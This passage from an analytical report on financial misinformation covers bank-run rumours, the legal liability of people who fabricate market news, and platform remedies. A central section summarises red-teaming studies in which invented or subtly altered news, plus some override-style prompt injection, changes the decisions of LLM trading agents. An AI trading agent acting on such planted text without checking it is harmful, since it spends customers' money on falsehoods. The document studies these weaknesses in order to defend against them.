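But the sample is small, and with six failures in 53 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 23%. Newspapers may also have been more willing to call a rumour baseless if the bank survived, which would make such runs look safer than they were. Runs can also happen faster now. A bank with a queue outside could pay slowly while it sent for cash, but SVB's customers moved billions electronically in a day. *Why Banks Fail* (Clifford, 2025) describes another paper by the same economists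 that casts doubt on the belief that panic often ruins healthy banks.

The 2019 rumour about Metro Bank, a British lender, fits the historical pattern. In May of that year WhatsApp messages claimed that the bank was about to fail, and customers queued at branches in west London to withdraw money and empty their safe-deposit boxes. The bank denied the rumour and stayed open. Earlier that year it had admitted to understating the riskiness of some of its loans, and it was trying to raise capital, so people had some reason to believe the rumour. It raised the money within days.

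In June 2014 a run closed Corporate Commercial Bank, one of Bulgaria's largest, where auditors later found enormous losses. A week later, messages spread by email, text and social media urged people to take their money out of another lender, First Investment Bank. Depositors withdrew about €400 million in a day. Bulgarian officials called the messages a deliberate attack, which would make them disinformation, and police arrested several suspects. First Investment Bank survived with government support. This run is the strongest modern example of one caused by messages alone, although Bulgarians had just seen a big bank close.

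In both countries the bank survived because it could find money quickly. Supporting the corrupted-information view would require a case in which a clearly sound bank lost its deposits because of a falsehood and could not get help in time. Neither the 2023 studies nor the newspaper records contain a clear example.

### Rumours made with AI

In November 2024 the FSB warned that generative AI could help people spread disinformation that causes bank runs. For a survey on this risk, published in February 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to make false headlines, websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe. Tech Monitor reports that they polled 500 people in the United Kingdom, of whom 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money after seeing such material and 27.2% somewhat likely. About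 80% said they were likely to share it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

The two firms projected from these answers that £10 of targeted advertising could move up to £1 million of deposits, and that 1,000 advertisements could prompt at least 405 people to act. Most people who see an online advertisement don't click on it, so this response would be extraordinarily high. The firms assumed that people would do what they said in the survey. Moving savings is harder than saying you would, since it means choosing another bank, opening an account and perhaps giving up interest. A real customer could also check the news or ask the bank first.

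People's behaviour in March 2023 suggests much lower figures than the survey's. Two American banks had just failed and the news was true and widely reported, yet retail payments at the banks with runs still looked normal. British savers were also guaranteed up to £85,000 per person at each bank when the survey came out. The survey is better evidence that people find AI-made rumours believable than that they would act on them.

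Another weakness of the survey is that it covered households, which did not drive the runs of 2023. An attacker who understood this would concentrate on the finance officers of companies with large uninsured balances. At Signature, top depositors held 62% of all deposits. A forged message to a few dozen such customers might do more damage than a million advertisements, although these customers could also more easily telephone the bank to check the message.

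## What AI trading agents do with false news

An AI trading agent, which relies on a large language model, may act on an alarming message about a bank without checking it, whereas a company's finance officer who gets the same message can call someone before moving money. In 2026 several brokers began to let ordinary customers trade through such agents.

### From a headline to an order

The agent that Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built for their experiments is about as simple as an agent can be. It consists of some 130 lines of code around a single request to a language model. For each share, an agent of this kind goes through five steps:

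1. It collects market data, such as recent prices, trading volume and moving averages.
2. It collects text, such as news headlines and social media posts.
3. It puts both into one prompt, together with its trading strategy, its current holdings and the money it can spend.
4. The model replies in a fixed format with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, a price at which to take a profit and a price at which to cut a loss.
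5. The program sends the order to a broker.

Older news-reading algorithms apply a fixed rule to a few labels. A language model weighs the whole text against the numbers each time, so it can respond to events that nobody wrote a rule for. But its owner can't tell in advance how much a particular headline will affect its decision, and none of the five steps checks whether the headline is true.

Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, announced its first version of AI agent trading in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that customers with some technical skill could connect their own agent to a separate account, and that the agent could spend only the money deposited there. In September the company put agents inside its app for its roughly 29 million customers. In a demonstration that Roberts (2026) watched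 for *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, a customer chose from two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and gave instructions in plain English. The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let customers connect agents, as does Interactive Brokers, according to Wang and Saxena.

According to Robinhood (2026), customers must approve each trade their AI agent makes unless they turn that setting off. This default gives a person the chance to stop a trade based on a false report. But the company also plans to let agents carry out standing instructions overnight, when customers may be asleep and unable to approve trades. For $8 a month, customers can also give their agents a feed that tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter" about thousands of American shares, so a rumour could reach an agent before any news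 organisation has investigated it.

### How often false news changed a decision

Wang and Saxena first recorded what their agent would do with 15 American stocks on one trading day, given ordinary news. It would have bought five and done nothing with the other ten. They then added one invented news item at a time and counted how often the agent changed its action or the number of shares it would trade. Including later variations, the experiments covered about 10,000 decisions.

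Invented news changed 62% of decisions on average. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions, the better-known way of attacking a language model, changed only 14%, or 16% excluding one kind of override that could not work because the agent had no tools to misuse. The likely reason is that the trading strategy tells the agent to use news, while an order to ignore the strategy conflicts with what the agent is supposed to do. A model that does well in standard security tests may therefore still trade on a false headline.

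Chance variation in the model's answers does not explain the result, because no decision changed when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompts 150 times without any invented news. In a further test with 22 kinds of invented event, the agent changed its decision in 55% of runs. Of those changes, 87% were in the direction the news implied, with the agent buying after good news or selling after bad news.

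The 62% figure, however, reflects how strongly the agent responds to news as well as how easily it is fooled. An agent that ignored all news would score 0%, but it would also miss every real event. Wang and Saxena did not measure how often true reports of the same events changed the agent's decisions, or how often human traders who saw the same text and could not check it would have changed theirs. Their agent could not search for a second source or read a denial. They added up to 240 other headlines to the feed without weakening the effect, but these were general market commentary. They left the harder test, in which genuine reports about the same company contradict the false one, for later work.

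The results also varied between shares, with averages ranging from 34% to 87%. In a smaller test on five shares, invented news changed 70% of decisions when the agent was set to trade aggressively and 28% when it was set to trade cautiously. The main comparison covers a single trading day, so the average might have been different under other market conditions.

### Larger and newer models

The main agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Wang and Saxena chose it for its speed, because news loses its value within minutes, and for its price, because a customer who follows many shares needs a cheap model. Robinhood made its lower-end model, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of the year, which gives this reasoning some support, but that model is far newer than GPT-4o-mini.

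The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with five other models. In the main test, each invented item appeared under a heading that marked it as adversarial, which should have made it easier to dismiss, so they also presented some items as ordinary headlines. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Model | Five items, marked as adversarial | Twelve items, marked as adversarial | The same twelve as ordinary headlines |
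|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 45% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | – | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0% | 46% |

These rates are not typical of false news in general, because the researchers picked items that had already worked well on GPT-4o-mini. The samples are also small. Each figure in the first column comes from 25 combinations of item and share, so differences of ten points could easily be due to chance. The zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much the design of a test can matter, since an investor who had seen only the marked version would have thought the model immune.

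GPT-4o was better than its smaller version at rejecting items that contradicted the market data in its prompt. It was hardly better at rejecting invented events, because nothing in the prompt showed that they had not happened. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, rejected invented events more often than GPT-4o but did worse on other items, so its average was about the same as GPT-4o's. Lack of information seems to be part of the problem, as it was for people who saw the false AP post of 2013.

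Robinhood offered none of these six models in September 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models it did offer. Current models might reject more false items, especially if they can search for confirmation before trading, but the results for GPT-5 are a reason not to assume they will.

### Teams of agents

Some developers divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such teams with a single agent on eight shares. In the first, a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the second, a star, three analysts separately study the company's finances, its share price and investors' mood, and an aggregator summarises their findings for the trader. In the third, a debate, three analysts read and answer one another over two rounds before the trader decides.

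A team might appear to resist false news only because it seldom trades. To account for this, the researchers compared each team's decisions on false news with the decisions that the same team and the single agent made on ordinary news.

| Arrangement | Changed, compared with the single agent's ordinary decision | Changed, compared with the team's own ordinary decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
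| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

In every run, at least one intermediate agent included the false story in its output. In the chain and star teams, the trader usually received it in a hedged summary and did not act on it. In the debate team, analysts who had all read the same item seemed to confirm one another, much as CNBC and Reuters did with the tariff headline.

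The star is the most promising result in the study, but the researchers did not test whether it would still react to a true report of a sudden event. It traded about as often as the single agent on ordinary news, though the comparison is weak because it covered only eight shares. The star also needs several requests to a model for each decision, so a trader who wants to be first might prefer the single agent, which is faster but makes more mistakes. Some traders make a similar choice in Dugast and Foucault's model of fast and careful trading.

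### Small edits and a month of trading

Most financial misinformation is subtler than an invented event. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a Bitcoin trading agent on real news with small changes, for instance to a figure or a stated cause. A program generated the changes and used the agent's reactions to choose the next ones. The agent kept a memory of earlier events and retrieved its own news from a collection of true and altered items.

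Altered items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, but only 26.67% of its decisions differed from those it made on clean news. This is less than half of Wang and Saxena's rate, perhaps because a small distortion gives less reason to trade than a dramatic event does. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Liu and colleagues used a different asset and a different kind of agent. Their program also altered the agent's instructions to induce biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only post on social media could not do.

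The agent was also given a structured summary of past prices so that it could judge whether the text fitted the market, and this made its decisions more stable. The method should work best while few other traders believe the story. Once other traders buy or sell because of the story, the price appears to confirm it, as happened with the tariff headline.

A changed decision does not necessarily lose money. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured profits instead. It replayed one October's prices for about 100 large Nasdaq-listed companies, and each agent started with $5,000. One agent chose its own tools and actions, while another followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

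| Agent and news | Return over the month | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible, no added news | 7.81% | 2.33% |
| Flexible, real news | 11.59% | 4.67% |
| Flexible, fake news | 5.26% | 4.92% |
| Fixed procedure, fake news | 5.83% | 0.99% |

Replacing real news with fake news cost the flexible agent about $317. The agent that followed a fixed procedure was not run on real news, so although it looks safer, the comparison can't show how much the fake news affected its results. That agent also kept almost three quarters of its money out of the market on average, which limited its losses whatever it read. The replay covered only one month, which is too short to separate skill from luck, and it left out trading costs.

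Wang and Saxena's replay shows that luck can play a large part in the results. Over two months and six companies' shares, false good news every day left the agent with $1,309 more on average than it would have had otherwise, because the shares it bought happened to rise. False bad news every day left it with $309 less. A single false item changed the final value by only about $30 to $125. The effect on trading was more consistent. One item of false good news led the agent to spend about $16,000 of its $20,000 on shares.

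All these replays used historical prices, which the agents' orders could not change. They therefore show how false news affects one investor, but not how it would affect a market full of agents.

### Whether agents copy other traders

Roberts suggests that agents might confer and buy or sell an asset together. Two groups of economists at or near central banks have examined related behaviour in simple games, but neither group used false news.

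In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an earlier experiment, replacing its 32 finance professionals with language models. Players trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each player can see earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

The models acted on their own signals more often than the professionals did. In the first version of the game, the models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second version, the figures were 97% and 51%. *Information cascades*, in which players disregard their own signals altogether, accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models disregarded their signals, they traded against the crowd.

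Some of this independence was a mistake. In one round the price had fallen to 15.52, and a model with a bad signal still bought. It reasoned that a bad signal leaves a 30% chance that the asset is worth 100, so the asset should be worth 30. But the price already reflected other people's information. A value of 15.52 is what one would calculate after two more bad signals than good ones:

100 × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 15.52.

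Another bad signal raises the powers from two to three and lowers the value to 7.3, so the model should have sold. An agent that makes this error is hard to draw into a bubble, but it also learns too little from other traders when they are right.

The agents could stop trading independently once somebody tries to make them more profitable. In the second version of the game, the price responded only weakly to trades, so earlier trades still contained useful information and copying them could be profitable. When Hansen and Lee told the models when to expect this, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the game's currency. A trading firm could not give such exact guidance in a real market, but it would presumably train its agents to copy trades when doing so seemed profitable.

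The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all much older than those brokers offer now. They were not purely logical, since very few of their decisions followed the signals correctly when Hansen and Lee reversed the usual association by using red for a good signal and green for a bad one.

### Whether agents would run on a sound fund

An investor may want to *redeem*, or sell their shares back to a fund, because the fund is weak or because others might redeem first. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had two kinds of program make this choice in a game. When the fund's finances are very strong, it can survive even if everyone redeems. When they are very weak, it fails whatever investors do. In between, it survives only if enough investors stay.

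The first kind of program learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate *Q* of what each action is worth and adjusts it after each result:

new *Q* = old *Q* + *a* × (payoff − old *Q*),

where *a* sets how fast it learns. All these programs ended up redeeming, even when the fund was strong enough that nobody had reason to leave.

Suppose, for example, that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8. If the learning rate *a* is 0.5 and the program has learned this average correctly, a single default cuts its estimate to 0.9. Redeeming now looks better, so the program seldom stays and rarely gets a result that would correct the estimate. This is the *hot stove effect*, named after a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

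The language models did not redeem when the fund was strong. But when its strength was in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions made different choices. In theory, either everyone or no one may redeem in this range, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs, and the prompt did not indicate which to expect. The models made different predictions about whether the others would redeem, and each did what it predicted the others would do.

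When Anand and colleagues gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models made the same choice much more often, as Goldstein and Pauzner's theory of bank runs predicts. The researchers present this as a possible remedy for unpredictable behaviour, but agreement is not always safer, since investors who all decide to leave a fund cause a run. The Q-learning programs did not respond to the extra information.

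Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that trading based on machine learning makes up 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. Language models may therefore not be the first or only AI to worry about. But the estimate covers many methods besides Q-learning, so it doesn't imply that most trading programs would join a run.

### Why these results are compatible

The agents in these experiments were answering different questions, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. False news easily changed agents' decisions in Wang and Saxena's tests, but language models herded less than professionals in one game and did not run on a strong fund in another.

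| Study | What the agents shared | What each had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | one false news item | whether the news justified a trade | most decisions changed |
| Hansen and Lee | a record of others' trades, but not their private signals | whether to copy others | mostly followed their own signals |
| Anand and colleagues | the state of the fund | what others would do next | Q-learners ran; language models varied when the outcome was uncertain |

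Trading agents can all make the same mistake even when each relies on its own information. If 100 agents follow independent signals that are right 70% of the time, about 70 of them trade in the right direction. If all 100 instead follow the same false headline, they all trade in the wrong direction, even though none has copied another. Economists call this *spurious herding*. Hansen and Lee state that they did not study the risk that widespread use of the same models will make trading more alike.

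Wang and Saxena argue that false news would change many trading agents' decisions in the same way, because thousands of agents read the same feeds and run on a few similar models. This is an inference, since they did not test a population of agents. It has some support, because the same items changed decisions in four models from three companies. But the unmarked items failed to change decisions in 28% to 54% of trials, and cautious settings made a large difference. Real customers would also give their agents different strategies and follow different shares.

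Agents would also react differently depending on how often they check the market. The false AP report went unchallenged for 132 seconds. An agent that checks every morning would probably have missed it or read it alongside the denial, while one that runs continuously could have traded at once. A merger rumour that circulates for weeks would reach both. If agents do trade in the same direction, slow rumours that nobody denies may be a greater danger than the brief hoaxes that most of the discussion is about.

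A better test would put many agents into one market where their orders move the price. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, began a project of this type with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank in June 2026. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare simulated portfolio managers built on language models with others that follow fixed rules, and look for the conditions that "amplify or dampen correlated decision-making". The researchers will also examine behaviour under stress and try out ways to influence it, according to the project's poster.

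The project could show whether agents that use the same model choose similar portfolios, and whether rule-based managers would take the other side of their trades. If those managers did, the market could absorb many identical mistakes. The published aims do not include false news, but researchers could use the same simulation to give some or all of the agents a false report and later a correction. The project deals with how managers divide money among assets over time, so its results may apply less to trading within seconds. BIS (2026) lists the project as ongoing.

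### How much money agents control

For now, the known sums that AI agents have access to are small. *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), 金融界's Chinese transcript of Robinhood's October call with analysts, says customers had more than $250 million in agent accounts. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers hold on Robinhood's platform.

The number of accounts is growing much faster than one would expect from that share. The Information reported more than 70,000 accounts in early July, when many customers were experimenting or using agents for research rather than trading. By late September there were more than 150,000. The October total divided by the September count is about $1,700 per account, less than a tenth of the $20,000 in Wang and Saxena's replay.

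Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which would be about 200 trades per account per day. Robinhood's announcement says that agents *use its tools* that often. Tools can look up prices as well as place orders, so the number of trades is probably far lower.

Even $250 million could be enough to move the price of a small company's shares. If $10 million of net buying raises an index by one basis point, as in the earlier example of price impact, the agents would raise it by only 0.25% by spending everything at once. But $250 million is about six times the average value of the small companies whose shares paid promoters praised on Seeking Alpha, so a false story about a company of that size would need to attract only a small fraction of the agents' money to move its price. Robinhood also plans to offer trading in some American shares at weekends, when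 there may be fewer other investors to take the opposite side.

The $250 million covers only one broker. Nobody has published a total for other brokers' customers or for the agents that hedge funds and individuals run themselves. Wang and Saxena point out that people with profitable agents usually keep them secret, so the public figures may leave out the agents that trade the most.

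## Rules for those who publish false reports and for platforms

A customer whose AI agent buys because of a false headline usually hasn't broken the law. The person who posted the headline may have, depending on what they knew, whether they meant to deceive and which country's rules apply. The platform that recommended the post is in a different legal position from both.

### What a regulator has to prove

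The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements about important facts, misleading omissions and other deceptive conduct "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security" (FindLaw, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). The rule does not mention intent, but the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that investors who sue must prove it, and in 1980 that the SEC must too. Most federal appeals courts also accept recklessness, which they treat as much worse than carelessness. A person who repeats a false claim they honestly believe is not guilty of fraud, but the Supreme Court held in 2019 that a person who knowingly passes on someone else's lie to investors can be.

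European law is stricter. Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), the Market Abuse Regulation, forbids spreading information, including rumours, that is likely to give false or misleading signals about a share or other financial instrument, if the person spreading it "knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading". This applies even if the person did not trade and the price did not move. Britain kept this wording when it left the EU. It also has a criminal offence of making misleading statements, for which prosecutors must prove at least recklessness.

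In China, article 56 of the Securities Law and article 16 of the Futures and Derivatives Law forbid anyone to invent or spread false or misleading information that disrupts the market. A newspaper commentary, 每日经济新闻's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万* (2026), describes both articles and argues that liability does not depend on making a profit. As described there, neither article mentions what the person knew.

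| Rule | State of mind | Honest but careless repost |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 10b-5 | intent, or in most courts recklessness | allowed |
| EU and UK Market Abuse Regulation, article 12 | knew or ought to have known | forbidden if the person should have realised the claim was false |
| UK misleading-statements offence | knowledge or recklessness | allowed |
| Chinese securities and futures laws | none stated | forbidden, judging by two cases from 2026 |

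The difference could decide a case over the tariff headline of April 2025. Under Rule 10b-5, the Hammer Capital owner's trading on the swing might be evidence of a motive, but the SEC would still have to prove that the owner knew the claim was false or ignored an obvious danger that it was. Under the European test, it might be enough that a recording of Hassett's interview existed and did not contain the reported statement.

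However, liability under article 12 depends on whether the person should have known that a claim was false, not just unconfirmed. Someone who repeats a merger rumour could search for hours without finding any sign that it is wrong. The European test is therefore weakest for rumours that are hard to disprove, which also seem to distort prices the longest.

None of these rules exempts anonymous accounts, but a regulator has to identify the owner before it can act. Brokers keep records of who traded, so a person who posts a rumour and trades on it is easier to find than one who only posts.

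### The forged bid for Touchstone Exploration

Between May and November 2024, Christopher Woolcott, from south-east London, bought almost £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration, an oil and gas company listed in London and Toronto. He then invented a £154 million takeover offer, about twice the company's market value. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) gives the details that emerged in court.

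Woolcott wrote to Touchstone as "Simon Jones" of a private equity firm, and forged a letter from the bank HSBC that showed £217 million in an account. He then met Touchstone's chief executive, Paul Baay, at a London hotel, using another name and a Boston accent, and urged the board to announce the offer. He also joined a group for Touchstone investors on the chat platform Discord, where he planned to leak the offer. He later told investigators that for the forgery he had used ChatGPT for templates and guidance, downloaded logos from Google and improvised the signatures.

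Baay thought the offer "too good to be true", and executives noticed inconsistencies in the documents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, opened a criminal investigation in March 2025. Its investigators traced three phone numbers used by the invented people to one handset. On 10 September 2026, Woolcott admitted one count of fraud and three of forgery; he had stood to gain if the bid was announced to the market (FCA, *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*). On 10 November he was sentenced to two years in prison, suspended for two years (FCA, *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company*, 2026). He must also do 200 hours of community service and pay just over £4,600 in costs (Colliander, *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud*, 2026).

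This was clearly an attempt at disinformation, but the charges were fraud and forgery, so the case did not test the "ought to have known" standard. ChatGPT also seems to have contributed little, since document templates are easy to find without it. The greater danger was that the board might believe the offer and announce it, which would have lent the company's authority to a false report.

### Seventeen articles about soda ash

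On 3 August 2026 the securities regulator in China's Sichuan province published a penalty against a trader for false articles about soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. According to 中国证券报's *用AI编造“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), the trader used AI to turn online rumours about a producer in Inner Mongolia into articles, and posted them on a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu.

| Date in 2023 | False claim | Articles | Reads by the next day |
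|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November | A boiler fault had stopped production for at least six months | 4 | 2,061 |
| 30 November | An earthquake had damaged the factory | 13 | 6,733 |

The trader made about 85,000 yuan (roughly $12,000) from soda ash futures in the same period. The regulator confiscated this profit and fined the trader another 400,000 yuan. The producer had told investors in a reply on 1 December 2023 that production was normal, according to 安 (2026), in *四川一男子2年前用AI编造“小作文”被追查*.

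These articles probably didn't move the price much. They had 8,794 reads in total, less than a hundredth of the estimated views of the "Walter Bloomberg" post about tariffs. The rumours were already circulating, so other people's versions may have had more influence. The trader argued that the profit had nothing to do with the false information, but the regulator treated all gains from trading during the period as illegal. It also rejected a plea of no fault because, in its view, someone who writes and publishes false articles without verifying them clearly acts intentionally. An American court would probably not accept a failure to check as sufficient proof of intent.

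In a Beijing case from May 2026, one blogger posted a false article about a listed company's chip orders and another rewrote it. 第一财经's *AI生成3000字股市谣言被处罚”上热搜，监管提醒AI不是“挡箭牌* (2026) reports the second blogger's defence that AI had generated the text and that failing to check it was a mistake made without malice. The regulator replied that a blogger with some influence should have realised that the article would disrupt the market. The regulator's reasoning is close to the European standard. A lawyer interviewed in 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) says that the method of writing makes no difference, because the law judges a person's intent and conduct.

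The two bloggers gained only 119.83 and 173.70 yuan, and the regulator fined them 200,000 and 250,000 yuan. The Securities Law sets a minimum fine of 200,000 yuan even when there is no gain. If someone expects to gain *G* when undetected, and to lose that gain and pay a fine *F* when caught, cheating stops being profitable once the chance of being caught exceeds

*G* / (*G* + *F*).

This is 85,000 / 485,000, or about 18%, for the soda ash trader and less than 0.1% for the blogger who gained 173.70 yuan. A minimum fine therefore deters small schemes much better than large ones. The soda ash trader also received the penalty late, two years and eight months after posting the articles.

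People can fabricate market news without AI. *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五* (王, 2026) reports that in 2023 an investor replaced "iron ore" with "soda ash" in a real news story about iron ore regulation and was fined 200,000 yuan. But AI makes it easier to produce many versions, and 每日经济新闻's commentary warns that AI models may later use false articles as reference material. A trading agent might then count thirteen articles from one account as thirteen sources, even if hardly anybody had read them.

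China's approach also shows a risk of punishing predictions. Reuters' *China to crack down on stock market fake news* reported a plan for the securities regulator to work with the police and internet authorities. In December 2025 officials closed or penalised a batch of accounts, according to Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025). In 2026 police in Sichuan punished a woman for an AI-written article, which they said distorted securities policy and made misleading predictions about share prices. Nobody can check a prediction when it is made, so authorities that can punish misleading predictions could also silence pessimists who later prove right.

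### Europe's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, Facebook and TikTok. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" from their services at least once a year. It lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including consumer protection;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
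- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, for example by changing how they rank content or labelling faked images. The measures must be proportionate and take account of freedom of expression.

The act's list of systemic risks does not include financial stability. The act uses "systemic" for risks to society from a platform's design, which is closer to Jalli's use of the word than to the Federal Reserve's. False market reports can still fall under the act, because a post that breaks the Market Abuse Regulation is illegal content, and a platform has to consider whether its ranking helps such posts to spread. This duty covers disinformation about a share and some careless misinformation, but not a bank customer's accurate warning.

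A regulator could also argue that a panic at several banks threatens public security. Rau (2026) does not discuss finance, but argues similarly in *Algorithmic Amplification of Negative Discourse as a Systemic Risk* that platforms must address the risk to civic discourse, elections and public security when their ranking systems favour hostile political posts. Adding financial stability to the list of risks would be clearer, but it would also give banks a new argument for suppressing accurate criticism. Any such change would therefore need to distinguish false reports from accurate but alarming ones.

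In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission found that X's blue badge deceived users because anyone could buy one without X properly checking who they were. Both accounts that spread the tariff headline had this badge. Proper identity checks might have made it clearer that "Walter Bloomberg" had no connection to Bloomberg News, but they would not have shown whether the headline was true.

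The Commission also faulted X for obstructing researchers' access to public data. This part of the decision may prove more useful, since outsiders need such data to learn how false financial posts spread. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to its recommendation system, including the switch to one based on Grok. Neither the fine nor the extension was a response to market rumours.

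### The American liability shield

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents a platform from being treated as the publisher of what its users post. It does not prevent federal criminal prosecutions. American courts have applied this protection even when a platform knew that a post was false. EU law also protects platforms, but a platform loses that protection for an illegal post if it knows about the post and does not act quickly.

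American courts disagree about whether section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2019 that it did. Another, in Philadelphia, held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that section 230 did not protect them. Even without that protection, investors who sued under Rule 10b-5 would have to prove that the platform meant to deceive them. This would be very difficult if its ranking software did not estimate whether posts were true.

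Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University whom 第一财经 quotes, wants to make platforms responsible for what their algorithms recommend. This would give platforms a reason to check reports, but probably too strong a reason not to recommend unverified ones. Suppose a platform earns $10 in advertising from recommending an unverified report and expects to pay $10,000 in damages if the report is false. On average, it would profit from recommending the report only if the chance that it is false is below 0.1%. Almost no early warning about a bank would meet that standard, even if it turned out to be accurate.

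### Slowing unconfirmed claims

A platform could instead let people post an unconfirmed market claim but wait before recommending it to people who don't follow the account. It could also make the claim harder to repost. Li and Gao's gate is one version of this idea, although it is based on expected reactions to a post, not on whether anyone has confirmed it.

Friction can reduce the reach of false reports more than that of true ones, even if it treats both alike. In the earlier example of reposting, if friction made each share lead to a tenth fewer further shares, the false story's average would fall from 6.7 shares to 4.3 and the true story's from 5 to 3.6. These are losses of 36% and 29%, so the measure has the drawback of limiting the true story almost as much as the false one.

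In January 2019, WhatsApp limited users worldwide to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated such limits and found that they could delay a message considerably but not stop a highly viral one. The rumour about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp in May 2019, when the limit was already in force. A delay can still help a bank by giving it time to arrange funding and answer questions.

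A delay would have been less effective against the tariff headline because many traders already followed the "Walter Bloomberg" account. Ordinary investors would have had to wait while professionals traded, which would be unfair whenever a claim was true.

Someone also has to decide what counts as confirmed. The White House denied on 7 April that Trump was considering a pause, then announced one two days later. The January 2023 thread about Silicon Valley Bank's losses came from an investor's account, and the bank had no incentive to confirm it. Requiring official confirmation would have slowed both claims and let the White House and the bank control when the public heard them. A short delay for claims that quote a named person would be easier to defend, because a platform or reader can look for the quotation.

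In the United States, a legal requirement to slow such posts would also face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court has protected some false statements as free speech, though not fraud, and in 2024 it indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected too. Platforms can voluntarily delay such posts without raising the same problem.

### Labels for origin and for AI

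A provenance label shows readers where a picture or text came from. In one common system, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed a file, and a platform displays that record. Such a label could have helped with the faked picture of the Pentagon in 2023. But a screenshot removes the record, and as long as most genuine pictures have no record, a missing one is weak evidence that a picture is fake.

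Labels are much less useful for short texts. The tariff headline was a line of text that anyone could have typed. The false AP report of 2013 would have passed a check of its origin, because hackers posted it from AP's real account.

Labelling AI-generated text can also reduce trust in accurate reports, because people can use AI to write those too. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, found that the label made people less likely to believe and share headlines, whether they were true or false. The effect was about a third as strong as that of labelling a headline false. The label therefore does not help an investor tell a real factory accident from an invented one.

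Rau favours badges that give more visibility to users who follow democratic norms of communication. A financial version could reward accounts that name their sources and correct mistakes promptly. Such badges would not directly restrict anyone's speech, but small accounts would lose reach relative to accounts with badges. The badges could also make rare errors more damaging, as with the trusted sources in Dugast and Foucault's model.

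### Corrections written by users

To prevent one political camp from controlling which Community Notes appear on X, the software predicts each user's rating of a note as

rating = *m* + *u* + *h* + *v* × *w*.

Here *m* is the average rating, *u* is how generous the rater is, and *v* and *w* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remainder, *h*, is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. X normally publishes a note if *h* is at least 0.4. If only people on one side like a note, the software attributes their approval to *v* × *w*, and *h* stays low.

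In a *JAMA* study, Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of COVID-19 vaccine notes that had passed this test and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. Notes about a merger rumour might be less accurate, because there is no published research to check the rumour against, as there is for medical claims.

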